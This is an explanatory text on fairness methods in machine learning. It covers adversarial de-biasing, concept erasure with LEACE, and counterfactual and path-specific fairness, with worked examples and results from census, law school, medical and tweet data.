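
Zhang and colleagues prove that adversarial de-biasing works if the adversary is good enough. If the best possible adversary, given each person's prediction, still infers their group no better than by guessing, then the predictions are statistically independent of the group and so satisfy demographic parity.

The proof measures the adversary's performance by its cross-entropy loss. For each person the adversary outputs a probability for each group, and its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the person's actual group. A probability of 50% costs 1 bit, for example. The argument has three steps:

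1. An adversary that ignores the prediction ŷ can do no better than output each group's share of the population. Its average loss is then H(r), the entropy of the attribute.
2. An adversary that uses ŷ does best by outputting each group's share among the people with that particular prediction. Its average loss is then the conditional entropy H(r | ŷ).
3. H(r | ŷ) is lower than H(r) whenever ŷ and r are related, and the two are equal only if ŷ and r are independent.

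If even the best adversary has a loss of H(r), the entropy of the protected attribute r, then the prediction ŷ carries no information about r. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true outcome y. If its lowest possible loss, H(r | ŷ, y), equals H(r | y), then ŷ carries no information about r beyond what y already provides.

"No better than guessing" has to refer to the adversary's loss, because its accuracy may not improve even when the model selects men and women at very different rates. About 67% of the people in the census income data are men. If a model selected 30% of the men and 10% of the women, men would make up 86% of those selected and 61% of those rejected. The adversary's best guess would be "man" either way, so it would be right 67% of the time, the same as without the predictions, but its loss would fall from 0.915 to 0.875 bits. The loss is also easy to misread,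 because a large gap in selection rates may lower it only slightly. With equal-sized groups, selecting 60% of men and 40% of women lowers it only from 1 bit to 0.97.

The proof assumes an optimal adversary, training that settles down, enough data and correct group labels. In practice each of these can fail.

### Information the adversary misses

A simple adversary gives a weaker guarantee. Zhang and colleagues note that if the adversary is a linear regression, defeating it removes only the linear relationship between prediction and group. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves centred on 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. A linear adversary cannot use the score to predict group, yet a cut-off of 1 selects 16% of the first group and 31% of the second. A simple adversary was enough in the example population because both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width.

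If the adversary sees only one score, a developer can check the de-biasing by comparing the two groups' scores directly, but a representation made up of hundreds of numbers is much harder to check. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained networks to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. An adversary tried to infer the author's race, gender or age from the network's representation of the tweet. Half of the tweets came from each group, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and by the end of training the adversary did no better.

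They then froze the network and trained a probe with the same design as the adversary on the same representations.

| Task and attribute | Probe's accuracy, no adversary in training | Probe's accuracy, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the probe's advantage over chance in the first row but hardly any of it in the last two. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the probe predicted race correctly 59.7% of the time in the sentiment task, so the first row understates how much information about race remained.

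One possible explanation is that the encoder is trained only against the current version of the adversary, while a probe can be trained on the finished encoder for as long as necessary. Elazar and Goldberg tested another explanation, that the network had hidden race, gender and age in its training tweets but not in new ones. They rejected it because probes also succeeded on the training tweets. They did find that the tweets whose authors' race the probes consistently identified contained rarer words, which may have appeared too few times in training for the network to learn to disguise them.

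Stronger adversaries helped only somewhat. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the probe's accuracy at predicting race in the sentiment task to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn its main task at all. Larger adversaries and heavier penalties reduced leakage in some tasks and increased it in others.

Even an accuracy of 56% permits a noticeable gap in decisions. A classifier that copied this probe would select one group 12 percentage points more often than the other, and at 59.7% the gap would be 19 points. The sentiment classifier may not have had such a gap, since it didn't necessarily use the leftover information. The risk is greater when an organisation shares the representation with others, who may build classifiers that do use it. The race labels are also an unusually hard case, because they were estimated partly from the words in people's tweets.

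### Training that does not settle

Zhang and colleagues also prove that if both models settle on fixed weights, the prediction does not help the adversary. The proof holds only if the adversary's loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the adversary's weights and concave (dome-shaped) in the predictor's. They acknowledge that most neural networks do not meet this condition, and that it is hard to guarantee that training will settle.

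Results on the census income data, with sex as the sensitive attribute, vary widely. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares adversarial de-biasing to a simple penalty that adds the difference between the groups' average predictions to the predictor's loss. *FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) compares eight methods, following the protocol of FFB, an earlier benchmark by Han and colleagues. For each method, *FAIRSPLIT* uses the setting with the smallest gap in selection rates among those that kept at least 95% of the ordinary model's average precision, a measure of how well it ranks people. The table gives gaps in percentage points, with the variation between training runs after the ± sign.

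| Comparison | Method | Gap in selection rates | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Ordinary network | 16.5 ± 0.9 | 8.4 ± 3.2 |
| | Adversary | 16.3 ± 7.5 | 14.2 ± 8.6 |
| | Simple penalty | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 20.2 ± 1.1 |
| Shkabrii and colleagues | Ordinary network | 19.4 ± 0.6 | 9.3 ± 2.0 |
| | Adversary | 6.1 ± 5.7 | 21.8 ± 9.5 |
| | Six other existing methods | 0.7 to 3.7 | 24.7 to 34.2 |
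| | FairSplit | 1.0 ± 0.9 | 8.2 ± 4.1 |

In the 2025 comparison, the adversary left the average gap in selection rates unchanged and made the result of any single run much less predictable. A single training run could easily produce a gap of 9 points or of 24. The adversary did better in the 2026 comparison, but every other method still produced a smaller gap. It also did worst on a set of celebrity photographs labelled as attractive or not, where it reduced the gap between men and women from 52.8 to 45.9 points. The other methods reduced it to between 18.3 and 37.2 points.

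The simple penalty is stable, probably because it has no adversary to train. However, it more than doubled the gap in true positive rates, which can happen when a method equalizes selection rates between groups whose base rates differ.

Both comparisons come from researchers presenting a new method of their own, who have less reason to tune the competition carefully. Tuning matters a great deal here. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, trained networks on the same census data with adversaries of different strengths:

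| Weight on the adversary | Overall error rate | Men's and women's error rates added together | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8% | 19.0 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 points |

At a weight of 5, the adversary removed most of the gap and added less than one percentage point to the error rate. At 0.1 it did not reduce the gap, and at 50 it added many more errors with almost no further gain in fairness. The 2018 census experiment by Zhang and colleagues also needed an adjusted training schedule. So the method can work well on these data, but a developer has to try several weights, repeat the training and measure the gap on people who were not in the training data.

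### Small samples and wrong group labels

The proof concerns the whole population, but an adversary learns from a sample, so the predictor may hide group membership for the people in that sample and reveal it for others. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, point out that many earlier methods use training data to estimate how unfair a later model could be, and that overfitting can make those estimates too low.

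Their own method, FRG, adds a separate test. It works as follows:

1. The developer chooses the largest acceptable gap in selection rates and a confidence level, then divides the data into two parts.
2. FRG uses the first part to train a representation, and then trains a new adversary to infer the sensitive attribute from it.
3. FRG runs this adversary on the second part and calculates an upper confidence limit for the gap between the groups.
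4. If the limit is below the acceptable gap, FRG returns the representation. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

The test can require a lot of data. Suppose the developer allows a gap of 5 points and wants 95% confidence, and the adversary assigns about half of the people to each group. With 1,000 test people from each group, the margin of error is about 4.4 points, so the representation passes only if the measured gap is below 0.6 points. With 10,000 from each group, the margin falls to 1.4 points, and the representation passes with a measured gap of up to 3.6 points.

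In experiments on three datasets, Luo and colleagues found that six competing methods either had at least a 10% chance of exceeding the chosen limit or predicted less accurately than FRG. FRG's guarantee assumes that the new adversary is the best possible one. Training this adversary separately means that the model doesn't change while the adversary learns, as it does in adversarial training, but a stronger adversary might find information that this one missed.

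Wrong group labels weaken the adversary in a different way. Suppose a model selects 60% of men and 40% of women, and the records list the wrong sex for a random 30% of each. Each recorded group then mixes men and women, so the 20-point gap shrinks to 0.4 × 20 = 8 points between the recorded groups. An ideal adversary would still detect the smaller gap, and removing it would also remove the gap between actual men and women. But the most an adversary could gain over guessing falls from 0.029 bits to 0.005, which an adversary trained in practice could easily miss among the random variation between batches.

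Systematic errors in group labels are worse than random ones. If a lender estimates race from surnames, its adversary learns to detect people with surnames typical of their race, and the predictor can pass the test while still treating people with atypical surnames differently.

I know of no direct test, among the comparisons above, of how an adversary performs with wrong labels. Shkabrii and colleagues tested wrong labels with FairSplit, which uses a statistical penalty instead of an adversary.

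On the celebrity photographs, FairSplit reduced the gap between men and women from 52.8 points to 18.3 with complete labels and to 28.0 with 30% of the labels missing. With 30% of the labels wrong, it no longer reduced the gap.

### Uses in medicine and image recognition

Adversarial training has also worked outside the standard test datasets. *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning* applied it to a model that quickly screens hospital patients for COVID-19. The sensitive attributes were the patient's ethnicity and the hospital that treated them. The hospital matters because a model can learn patterns specific to one hospital and then fail at another. Adversarial training brought the model closer to equalized odds, and the researchers tested it on four independent groups of hospital patients.

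The screening model's negative predictive value, the share of patients it cleared who did not have COVID-19, stayed above 98%. That figure is less impressive when few patients are infected, because if 2% have the disease, a model that clears everybody also reaches 98%. The improvement in equalized odds is better evidence, because it is based on true and false positive rates, which do not depend on how common the disease is. *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning* (Yang, Soltan and colleagues, 2023) later used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for the same screening task.

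In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) used 20,792 photographs of people doing 200 different activities, such as frying or pedaling. Their classifier first scores each photograph for named concepts, such as "a stove" or "a kitchen", then predicts the activity from those scores. The concept scores still revealed gender, even though this design should keep irrelevant details of a person's appearance out of the prediction.

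Bias here means how much more the predicted activities revealed about gender than the true activities did, after random mistakes were added to the true ones to match the model's performance. The concept classifier's bias was 8.2 percentage points, only slightly lower than the 8.7 of an ordinary network. Removing the concepts most closely tied to gender and retraining did not help, because the model then leaked gender through other concepts. Keeping only each picture's strongest concepts worked better, and adding an adversary brought the total reduction in bias to 28%, with very little loss of accuracy. Both the adversary and the bias measure used only the classifier's output, so this result does not account for any gender information leaked from inside the model.

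### The cost of equal selection rates

Zhao and Gordon prove that if a model satisfies demographic parity, even through training against a perfect adversary, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

The proof needs only counting. In any group, let p be the base rate and s the selection rate. Let FP be the share of the group that the employer wrongly hires and FN the share that it wrongly rejects. Each wrong hire raises s above p and each wrong rejection lowers it, so

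s − p = FP − FN

The group's error rate is FP + FN, which can't be smaller than the difference between FP and FN, whichever is larger. So the error rate is at least |s − p|. Adding the two groups together gives

error₀ + error₁ ≥ |s₀ − p₀| + |s₁ − p₁| ≥ |p₁ − p₀| − |s₁ − s₀|

Under demographic parity, the last term is zero, so the minimum is the difference in base rates. Any remaining gap in selection rates lowers that minimum by the size of the gap.

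In the example population, the base rates are 50% for group 0 and 76% for group 1, so if an employer selects equal shares of both groups, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 26%. This is true even for an employer who could foresee everyone's performance and would otherwise make no mistakes. That employer could hire 76% of each group and wrongly hire 26% of group 0, or hire 50% of each and wrongly reject 26% of group 1. Any rate in between divides the mistakes between the groups.

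The real employer has only a noisy test score, and the two groups' error rates add up to far more than this minimum. The total is 56% for the aware model and 63% for the adversarial one (37% in group 0 and 26% in group 1). Demographic parity therefore adds 7 points to the total here, and most of the errors come from the test. In the census results, too, even the ordinary network's error rates added up to 27.5%, more than the 19.7-point difference between the base rates of men and women.

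The bound gives both groups equal weight, so overall accuracy can conceal the cost if a small group bears most of it.

The bound does not apply to the celebrity photographs, because the ordinary network's selection rates for men and women differed by 52.8 points, more than the 40-point difference in base rates. The adversary could therefore narrow the gap to 45.9 points without necessarily losing accuracy, and average precision rose slightly. A model must make some errors to get the gap below 40 points. In a controlled experiment, Shkabrii and colleagues changed only the difference in base rates. As it grew from 5 to 45 points, FairSplit's loss in average precision grew from 0.9 to 6.7 points.

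These errors are all measured against the recorded labels. If group 1's extra point in the example population is undeserved, the true base rate is 50% in both groups, and the lower bound on true errors is zero. Equalized odds imposes no such bound whether or not the point is deserved, because a perfect predictor satisfies it.

### Models that cannot see the group

Laws in many countries restrict decisions based on group membership, so developers often use it in training but keep it out of the finished model. The model must then rely on proxies for it, like hair length in the simulation by Lipton and colleagues.

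The example population shows how much this can change the ranking of applicants. Suppose each applicant also has a trait h that has nothing to do with skill. Within each group, h follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, and its mean is 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1. An employer who uses the test score u and h but not r can give both groups the same average score only by giving h the same weight as u with the opposite sign, which means ranking people by u − h.

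This score has a mean of 0 and a variance of 3 in both groups, so no adversary can use it to predict an applicant's group. But each unit of h now cancels one point on the test. Of two applicants picked at random from the same group, the one with the lower test score has about a 20% chance of ranking higher. Within each group, the correlation between the score and later performance falls from 0.50 to 0.41. An employer who could subtract r itself would keep the order within each group unchanged.

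Lipton and colleagues point out another advantage of using the group openly. An employer with separate cut-offs can add a rule that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a place they would have had under the ordinary model, whereas using proxies doesn't guarantee this.

Blind models also give developers an odd incentive to collect inputs that reveal the group but don't help predict the outcome. In the example, h is useless for predicting performance, but a linear model can't achieve parity without it. If the other inputs reveal the group exactly, a blind model effectively has access to the group.

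Proxies can also affect what people choose to do. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) discusses the graduate admissions data, in which an applicant's subfield served as a proxy for gender. A blind model could equalize admission rates by favouring applicants in human-computer interaction, which more women had chosen in the past, over those in machine learning. That would disadvantage women who applied to study machine learning and could discourage others from entering the field.

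### Erasure without an adversary

Concept erasure removes an attribute from a finished representation by calculation, with no adversary and no further training of the network. One widely used method is LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, give its formula for a representation E with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ:

E′ = E − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (E − μ)

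Read from right to left, the formula first centres the representation and rescales it so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. P then picks out the one direction along which the two groups' averages differ. LEACE converts that component back to the original scale and subtracts it from the representation. Of all linear methods that make the groups' averages equal, LEACE changes the representation least, measured by mean squared distance.

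If a representation has the same average in both groups, so does every linear score computed from it, and no linear adversary can then beat a constant guess under any convex loss, including cross-entropy. LEACE uses a formula to make the averages equal, so it avoids unstable training and doesn't need to find the best linear adversary. However, the averages are exactly equal only on the data used to calculate the formula, and a nonlinear probe may still recover the attribute.

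Erasure doesn't solve the problem with proxies either. If LEACE receives u and h from the example population, the only linear information it leaves is u − h, the same score that reorders a fifth of pairs within each group. If it receives u alone, it removes everything.

He and colleagues studied how hospitals can share representations of medical images, instead of the images themselves, so that recipients can predict something such as a diagnosis without learning a sensitive attribute. A hospital can try to equalize the groups' average representations overall, as LEACE does, or separately among people with each diagnosis. If the diagnosis and the sensitive attribute are associated, it can't do both and still keep any linear information about the diagnosis.

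The example population shows why. Let m₁ be the average representation of good hires and m₀ that of bad hires, and suppose that erasure has made both the same for the two groups. Good hires make up 76% of group 1 and 50% of group 0, so the difference between the groups' overall averages is

(0.76m₁ + 0.24m₀) − (0.50m₁ + 0.50m₀) = 0.26(m₁ − m₀)

This is zero only if m₁ = m₀, in which case no linear model can distinguish good hires from bad ones. This is the same conflict as the one between demographic parity and equalized odds, but here it appears before anyone makes a decision.

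He and colleagues tested LEACE on 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, using representations from four image models. For all four models, information about the sensitive attribute remained among people with the same value of the other attribute. The usual overall check missed more of this information when the two attributes were more strongly associated.

They found the same problem in chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which is a sign of past treatment. After LEACE, an attacker with only the representations did worse at detecting tubes than someone who knew only the diagnosis, so the data would look safe. Yet among patients with the same diagnosis, the representations still revealed who had a tube.

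Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalizes the averages separately for each diagnosis. In linear models that predict the diagnosis, it recovered most of the accuracy that LEACE lost. Among patients with the same diagnosis, its leak stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's. To calculate TC-LEACE, a hospital needs records of both the diagnosis and the sensitive attribute for the same patients.

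## What does counterfactual fairness require, and how is a predictor built to meet it?

Counterfactual fairness depends on what a model would have predicted for a particular person had they belonged to a different group. An adversary can detect that predictions differ between groups, but it cannot provide this individual prediction. To find it, a developer has to estimate what the person's test scores, schooling or job history would have been in the other group.

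### Computing a counterfactual

Kusner and colleagues use a framework developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A causal model in this framework has background variables, which nothing else in the model affects, and one equation, called a structural equation, for each remaining variable. The example population has the following:

- v = r + e₁
- u = v + e₂
- w = v + e₃
- y = 1 if w is above 0, and otherwise 0

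The background variables are the difference between an applicant's skill and their group's average (e₁), their luck on the test (e₂) and their luck in later performance (e₃). Each equation runs only from cause to effect. Training that raises an applicant's skill v also raises their expected test score u, but mistyping the score does not change their skill.

Suppose an applicant from group 1 scores 0.4 on the test. Finding the score they would have had in group 0 takes three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction:

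1. Infer the background variables from what is known. Since u = r + e₁ + e₂, the sum e₁ + e₂ must be 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. The employer can't tell how much of this is skill and how much is luck, but the best guess is −0.3 for each.
2. Set r to 0 and leave the other equations alone.
3. Recompute everything that r affects, with the same background variables. The test score becomes 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, and the best estimate of skill falls from 0.7 to −0.3.

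We can calculate the counterfactual test score exactly even though the applicant's skill is uncertain, because the score depends only on the sum of e₁ and e₂. The "same person" in the other group has the same background variables but one point less skill.

### The definition

Kusner and colleagues write A for the sensitive attribute, X for the other observed variables and U for all the background variables (this capital U has nothing to do with the test score u). A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person with X = x and A = a,

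P(Ŷₐ(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷₐ′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here y is any possible prediction, and a′ is any other value A can take. Ŷₐ′(U) is the prediction the model makes after the developer sets A to a′ and recomputes everything A affects. The facts after the vertical bar are the same on both sides because both predictions concern the same real person. The developer uses those facts to infer U, but they may not determine it exactly, so the definition compares probabilities.

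Requiring only equal average predictions for the two groups after such a change would be weaker. A model could meet that requirement by discriminating strongly against half of the people and strongly in favour of the other half, as Kusner and colleagues point out. Counterfactual fairness does not require accuracy, however, so a model that gives everyone the same score satisfies it.

A simpler test, which changes only the attribute in someone's record, can give the opposite answer. The table shows both tests for the applicant from group 1 who scored 0.4. The employer hires anyone whose result is above 0.

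| Model | Actual applicant (r = 1, u = 0.4) | Only r edited (r = 0, u = 0.4) | Counterfactual (r = 0, u = −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aware: 0.7u + 0.7r | 0.98 | 0.28 | −0.42 |
| Unaware: u + 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.79 | −0.21 |
| Adversarial: 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.24 |

Every unaware model passes the editing test because r is not one of its inputs, but this one would have rejected the same applicant in group 0. The adversarial model fails the editing test but gives the applicant the same score in both worlds. Across the population, moving people to the other group would reverse the unaware model's decision for 23% of applicants and the aware model's for 42%.

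Comparing two real people with the same test score is misleading for the same reason. If one person from each group scores 0.4, the person from group 0 did better relative to their group. Their background variables therefore differ, and a counterfactually fair model can treat them differently.

### Which inputs are safe

Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only non-descendants of A, the variables that A does not affect either directly or through other variables. The proof follows the three steps:

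1. Both sides of the definition start from the same facts, x and a, so abduction gives the same distribution for U.
2. The action step changes only the value of A.
3. For any given values of U, the model computes a non-descendant W from its causes. Neither A nor any descendant of A is among them, since otherwise W would be a descendant too. W therefore has the same value whether A is a or a′, and so does any function of such variables. This is true for every value of U, so the predictions have the same distribution on both sides.

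Background variables are not descendants of A because nothing in the model affects them, so a predictor may use them if the developer can infer them. The predictor may also use descendants of A if A's effect cancels out, as in the car insurance price that used both race and colour preference.

Under this result, a predictor may also use anything that causes A. If the graph has an arrow from a mother's race to her child's race, a predictor could use the mother's race without breaking the rule. Kusner and colleagues reply that the developer should then treat the mother's race as a sensitive attribute too.

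Counterfactual fairness can rule out even a perfect forecast. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, a qualified person defaults on a loan because prejudiced employers would not hire them. A bank that correctly predicts this default violates counterfactual fairness, because the same person would have had a job and repaid the loan had they belonged to the other group. The bank could use the person's qualifications instead, if group membership does not affect those qualifications, but it would then lend to some people who will not repay. Kusner and colleagues concede that this may seem unfair to banks. They believe such lending could weaken discrimination in the long run but do not test this.

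### Three ways to build a predictor

Kusner and colleagues describe three levels of construction, each with stronger assumptions than the one before.

At level 1, the predictor uses only observed non-descendants of the attribute. The developer needs to know which variables the attribute affects but doesn't need any equations. Few variables usually qualify, because race and sex can affect schooling, work, income and where people live.

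At level 2, the developer assumes that an unobserved quantity, such as a student's knowledge, partly causes the observed variables, and estimates that quantity from them. The relationships can include random noise, so the estimate is a range of likely values for each person.

At level 3, the developer assumes that each observed variable equals a function of its causes plus an error term that the attribute does not affect. The error term is then the residual, the difference between a person's actual value and the value the function predicts. The predictor uses these residuals as inputs.

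Kusner and colleagues give a general procedure, FairLearning, for training a predictor once the causal model is in place:

1. For each past case, draw several likely values of the background variables, given that person's observed data and sensitive attribute.
2. Replace the case with several copies, each with one of the drawn values and the original outcome.
3. Train a predictor on the copies, using only the background variables and any observed non-descendants as inputs.
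4. For a new person, infer the background variables in the same way and average the resulting predictions.

The procedure uses the sensitive attribute to infer the background variables, but the predictor does not receive the attribute directly. The inference does not use the recorded outcome, because a new applicant does not have one yet.

### The job applicants

The residual method is easy to apply to the example population. Average test scores are 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1, so a regression of u on r predicts a score of r, and the residual is u − r. From the structural equations,

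u − r = e₁ + e₂

The right side contains only background variables, so r does not affect it. Any score that depends only on u − r is therefore counterfactually fair.

The most accurate cut-off is u − r = −1. Zhang and colleagues' adversarially trained model, whose score equals 0.6 × (u − r + 1), has the same cut-off, so both methods select the same people.

To reach this result, the adversarial method needs many rounds of training but no causal graph. The residual method needs one simple regression, but the developer must assume that r causes the whole difference in average scores. The two methods can disagree in other populations.

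A level 2 model would infer e₁, each applicant's skill relative to their group, and its best estimate would be (u − r)/2. Ranking applicants by this estimate gives the same order as ranking them by the residual. The random draws in FairLearning make predictions less accurate, though. Expected later performance rises by half a point for each point of u − r. If the employer trains a linear predictor of performance on random draws of e₁, its averaged predictions rise by only a quarter of a point, because half of the variation in the draws is noise.

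### Predicting grades at law school

Kusner and colleagues tried their method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They wanted to predict students' average first-year grades from their college grades and their scores on the law school entrance exam, the LSAT. The sensitive attributes were race and sex. They believed that these affected all three measures, so a level 1 model had no observed inputs to use.

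For level 2, they assumed that a student's knowledge, race and sex all influence college grades, LSAT scores and first-year grades. They inferred each student's knowledge and used it to predict first-year grades. For level 3, they predicted college grades and LSAT scores from race and sex, then used the two residuals as inputs. They trained the models on 80% of the data and measured the errors on the rest. The table gives the root-mean-square error, which measures the typical size of an error and gives extra weight to large ones.

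| Model | Inputs to the predictor | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | College grades, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | College grades, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair, level 2 | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair, level 3 | Residuals of college grades and LSAT | 0.918 |

The level 3 model's error is about 5% larger than the full model's, and the level 2 model's is about 6% larger. Level 3 probably does better because its two residuals keep all the differences between students of the same race and sex, while level 2 reduces them to a single quantity.

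The level 2 model gives knowledge the same distribution in every group, an assumption the researchers chose rather than derived from the survey. The model therefore attributes all differences between the groups' average grades and scores to race and sex.

They then checked whether the full and unaware models were counterfactually fair. They treated the level 2 model as true, fitted it to the survey, and used it to generate data for students with their actual race and sex, and again with a different race or sex. Changing race shifted the full model's predicted grades and, somewhat less, the unaware model's. Changing sex made little difference to either, because sex had only a weak effect on college grades and LSAT scores in the fitted model.

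This test can't check the causal model, because it uses that model to generate the students. If the model is wrong, the generated students are wrong too, and the comparison can't show how the predictors would treat real students. Kusner and colleagues respond that researchers usually assess causal methods on data that meet the methods' assumptions, and that checking the causal model is a separate task.

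### When some effects of the attribute are acceptable

Counterfactual fairness removes every effect of the sensitive attribute, which sometimes seems excessive. The best-known example is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) analyses the records of 4,526 applicants, in which the university admitted 45.5% of the men and 30.4% of the women. The difference arose because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Once Chiappa and Gillam took the choice of department into account, sex made no difference to admission.

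For example, suppose one department admits 60% of its applicants and another admits 20%, and neither favours men or women. If 65% of men and 25% of women apply to the first department and the rest apply to the second, the university admits 46% of men and 30% of women.

Department is a descendant of sex here. To meet the original definition, the university would have to work out which department each woman would have chosen as a man. Path-specific counterfactual fairness lets the developer decide which routes from the attribute to the decision are unfair, and changes the attribute only along those routes. If only the direct route is unfair, a woman must get the decision she would have got had the university treated her as a man who applied to the department she actually chose. In symbols, the comparison uses

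Y(a′, M(a))

where a is her actual sex, a′ is the other sex, M(a) is the department she chose and Y is the decision. If the developer counts every route as unfair, this becomes ordinary counterfactual fairness, as *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) notes.

*Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) uses a medical comparison to explain the seemingly odd step of giving someone one sex for one purpose and another sex for another. A non-smoker who wears a nicotine patch has a smoker's exposure to nicotine but a non-smoker's exposure to smoke, so doctors can study the effects of nicotine and smoke separately.

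We can't tell from the data which routes are fair. Kusner and colleagues accept the route through department because they think applicants control their choice of department. Someone who thinks schools steered girls away from mathematics could reject that route. Nabi and Shpitser add that the answer depends on the job, since it may be reasonable to require a test of physical strength for construction work but not for accountancy.

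### Removing only the unfair routes

Nabi and Shpitser fit a model to the data as closely as possible while keeping the effect along the unfair routes within set limits. They tried this on the COMPAS data, treating the effect of race through prior convictions as fair and its direct effect on predicted reoffending as unfair. In the unconstrained model, changing a defendant's race from white to black multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3. Limiting this factor to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while dropping race from the model reduced it to 64.0%.

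That model consisted of many decision trees. Nabi and Shpitser note that in a linear regression, eliminating the direct effect in this way is the same as dropping the attribute. In the wage example, their method would therefore produce the unaware model, which overstates the value of a year of education.

Chiappa and Gillam avoid this by fitting the model without constraints and correcting each person's data afterwards. In the wage example, the fitted equation is 6 + x − 4s, where x is years of education and s is group. Suppose that membership of group 1 also causes its members to have two years less education. A worker from group 1 with 12 years of education earns €14 an hour on average, and the corrections would be as follows:

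- If only the direct effect on pay is unfair, the developer removes the €4 penalty and predicts €18.
- If the effect on education is unfair too, the developer also raises the worker's education to 14 years and predicts €20.

If education also affected a third variable, such as occupation, the developer would recompute that variable from the corrected education value. The prediction would still include the worker's own deviation from the group average.

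To test their method on data where the right answer was known, Chiappa and Gillam altered the Berkeley records so that the university directly favoured men. A model that used both sex and department predicted the altered decisions with 71.6% accuracy, and one that used only the legitimate effect of department reached 67.9%. Their method reached 67.1%, so most of the accuracy it gave up compared with the first model had come from reproducing discrimination.

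They also used census income data, treating the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status as unfair. Nabi and Shpitser's method was 72% accurate on this data, partly because it averages over the variables on the unfair routes instead of using each person's own values. Chiappa and Gillam's method reached 80.2% after 8,000 training steps, compared with 82.9% without the correction. But it needs a penalty to keep the inferred latent variables from depending on sex. With more training under this penalty, accuracy fell to 74.0%, no better than giving everyone the same prediction.

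### Correcting an existing model

All these constructions train a new predictor, but a company may have bought its model. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes plug-in counterfactual fairness, which averages a model's predictions for a person's actual and counterfactual data, weighted by the probability of each group. For the applicant from group 1 who scored 0.4, the aware model's scores are 0.98 and −0.42, which average 0.28. For any applicant in the example population, the average is 0.7 × (u − r + 1), so the cut-off is again u − r = −1.

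Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, also adjust the output of an existing model. Their method needs an estimate of each person's latent ability, which the sensitive attribute must not affect. It sorts people into bands of similar ability and compares the model's predictions within each band. Suppose the model predicts a grade of 12 for a woman, higher than for 70% of the women in her band, and a grade of 14 for the man at the same rank among the men in that band. If the groups are equally large, the method changes both predictions to 13.

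This method uses a slightly different counterfactual, which keeps the person's ability the same but redraws chance events. For example, a student whose neighbour distracted them from their homework might not be distracted in the counterfactual world.

The adjustment doesn't require retraining or recorded outcomes. Generali Lince and colleagues prove an upper limit on the remaining unfairness, but halving this limit requires data from roughly eight times as many people. The proof also assumes that a known formula recovers a person's ability exactly from their data and group.

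### Decisions that affect later decisions

Some systems make many decisions about the same person. In the PowerED study, a program chose each week whether to give a patient at risk of opioid misuse a short automated call, a longer one or a live call with a counsellor. It learned from patients' reports of their pain and medication use. *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions for cultural reasons. The program could therefore underestimate their pain and give them fewer live calls, even without using ethnicity.

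The patient's group can affect this week's pain report directly, and also through last week's report and the call that followed it. Wang, Shi and colleagues therefore extend the residual method from week to week:

1. Predict this week's pain score from the patient's group, last week's score and last week's call, and calculate the residual.
2. Make the same prediction for the other group, using last week's counterfactual score and the call the patient actually received.
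3. Add the residual to get this week's counterfactual score, and repeat for the next week.

The program then bases its choice on a list of scores, one for each group the patient could have belonged to. If the estimates are right, this list is the same whichever group the patient actually belongs to, so the choice is counterfactually fair.

This method assumes a residual means the same thing in each group. Suppose pain scores average 4 in one group with a standard deviation of 2, and 5 in the other with a standard deviation of 1. A patient in the first group who reports 6 is one standard deviation above average. Adding their residual of 2 to the other group's average gives 7, which is two standard deviations above that average. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the patient's percentile the same,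 which gives 6 if both groups' scores follow bell curves.

Several methods were applied to 12 weeks of data from 207 PowerED patients. The table shows the estimated share of weekly decisions that would change if a patient's attribute were different.

| Method | Education | Ethnicity | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware | 45% | 46% | 66% | 35% |
| Unaware | 17% | 17% | 6% | 13% |
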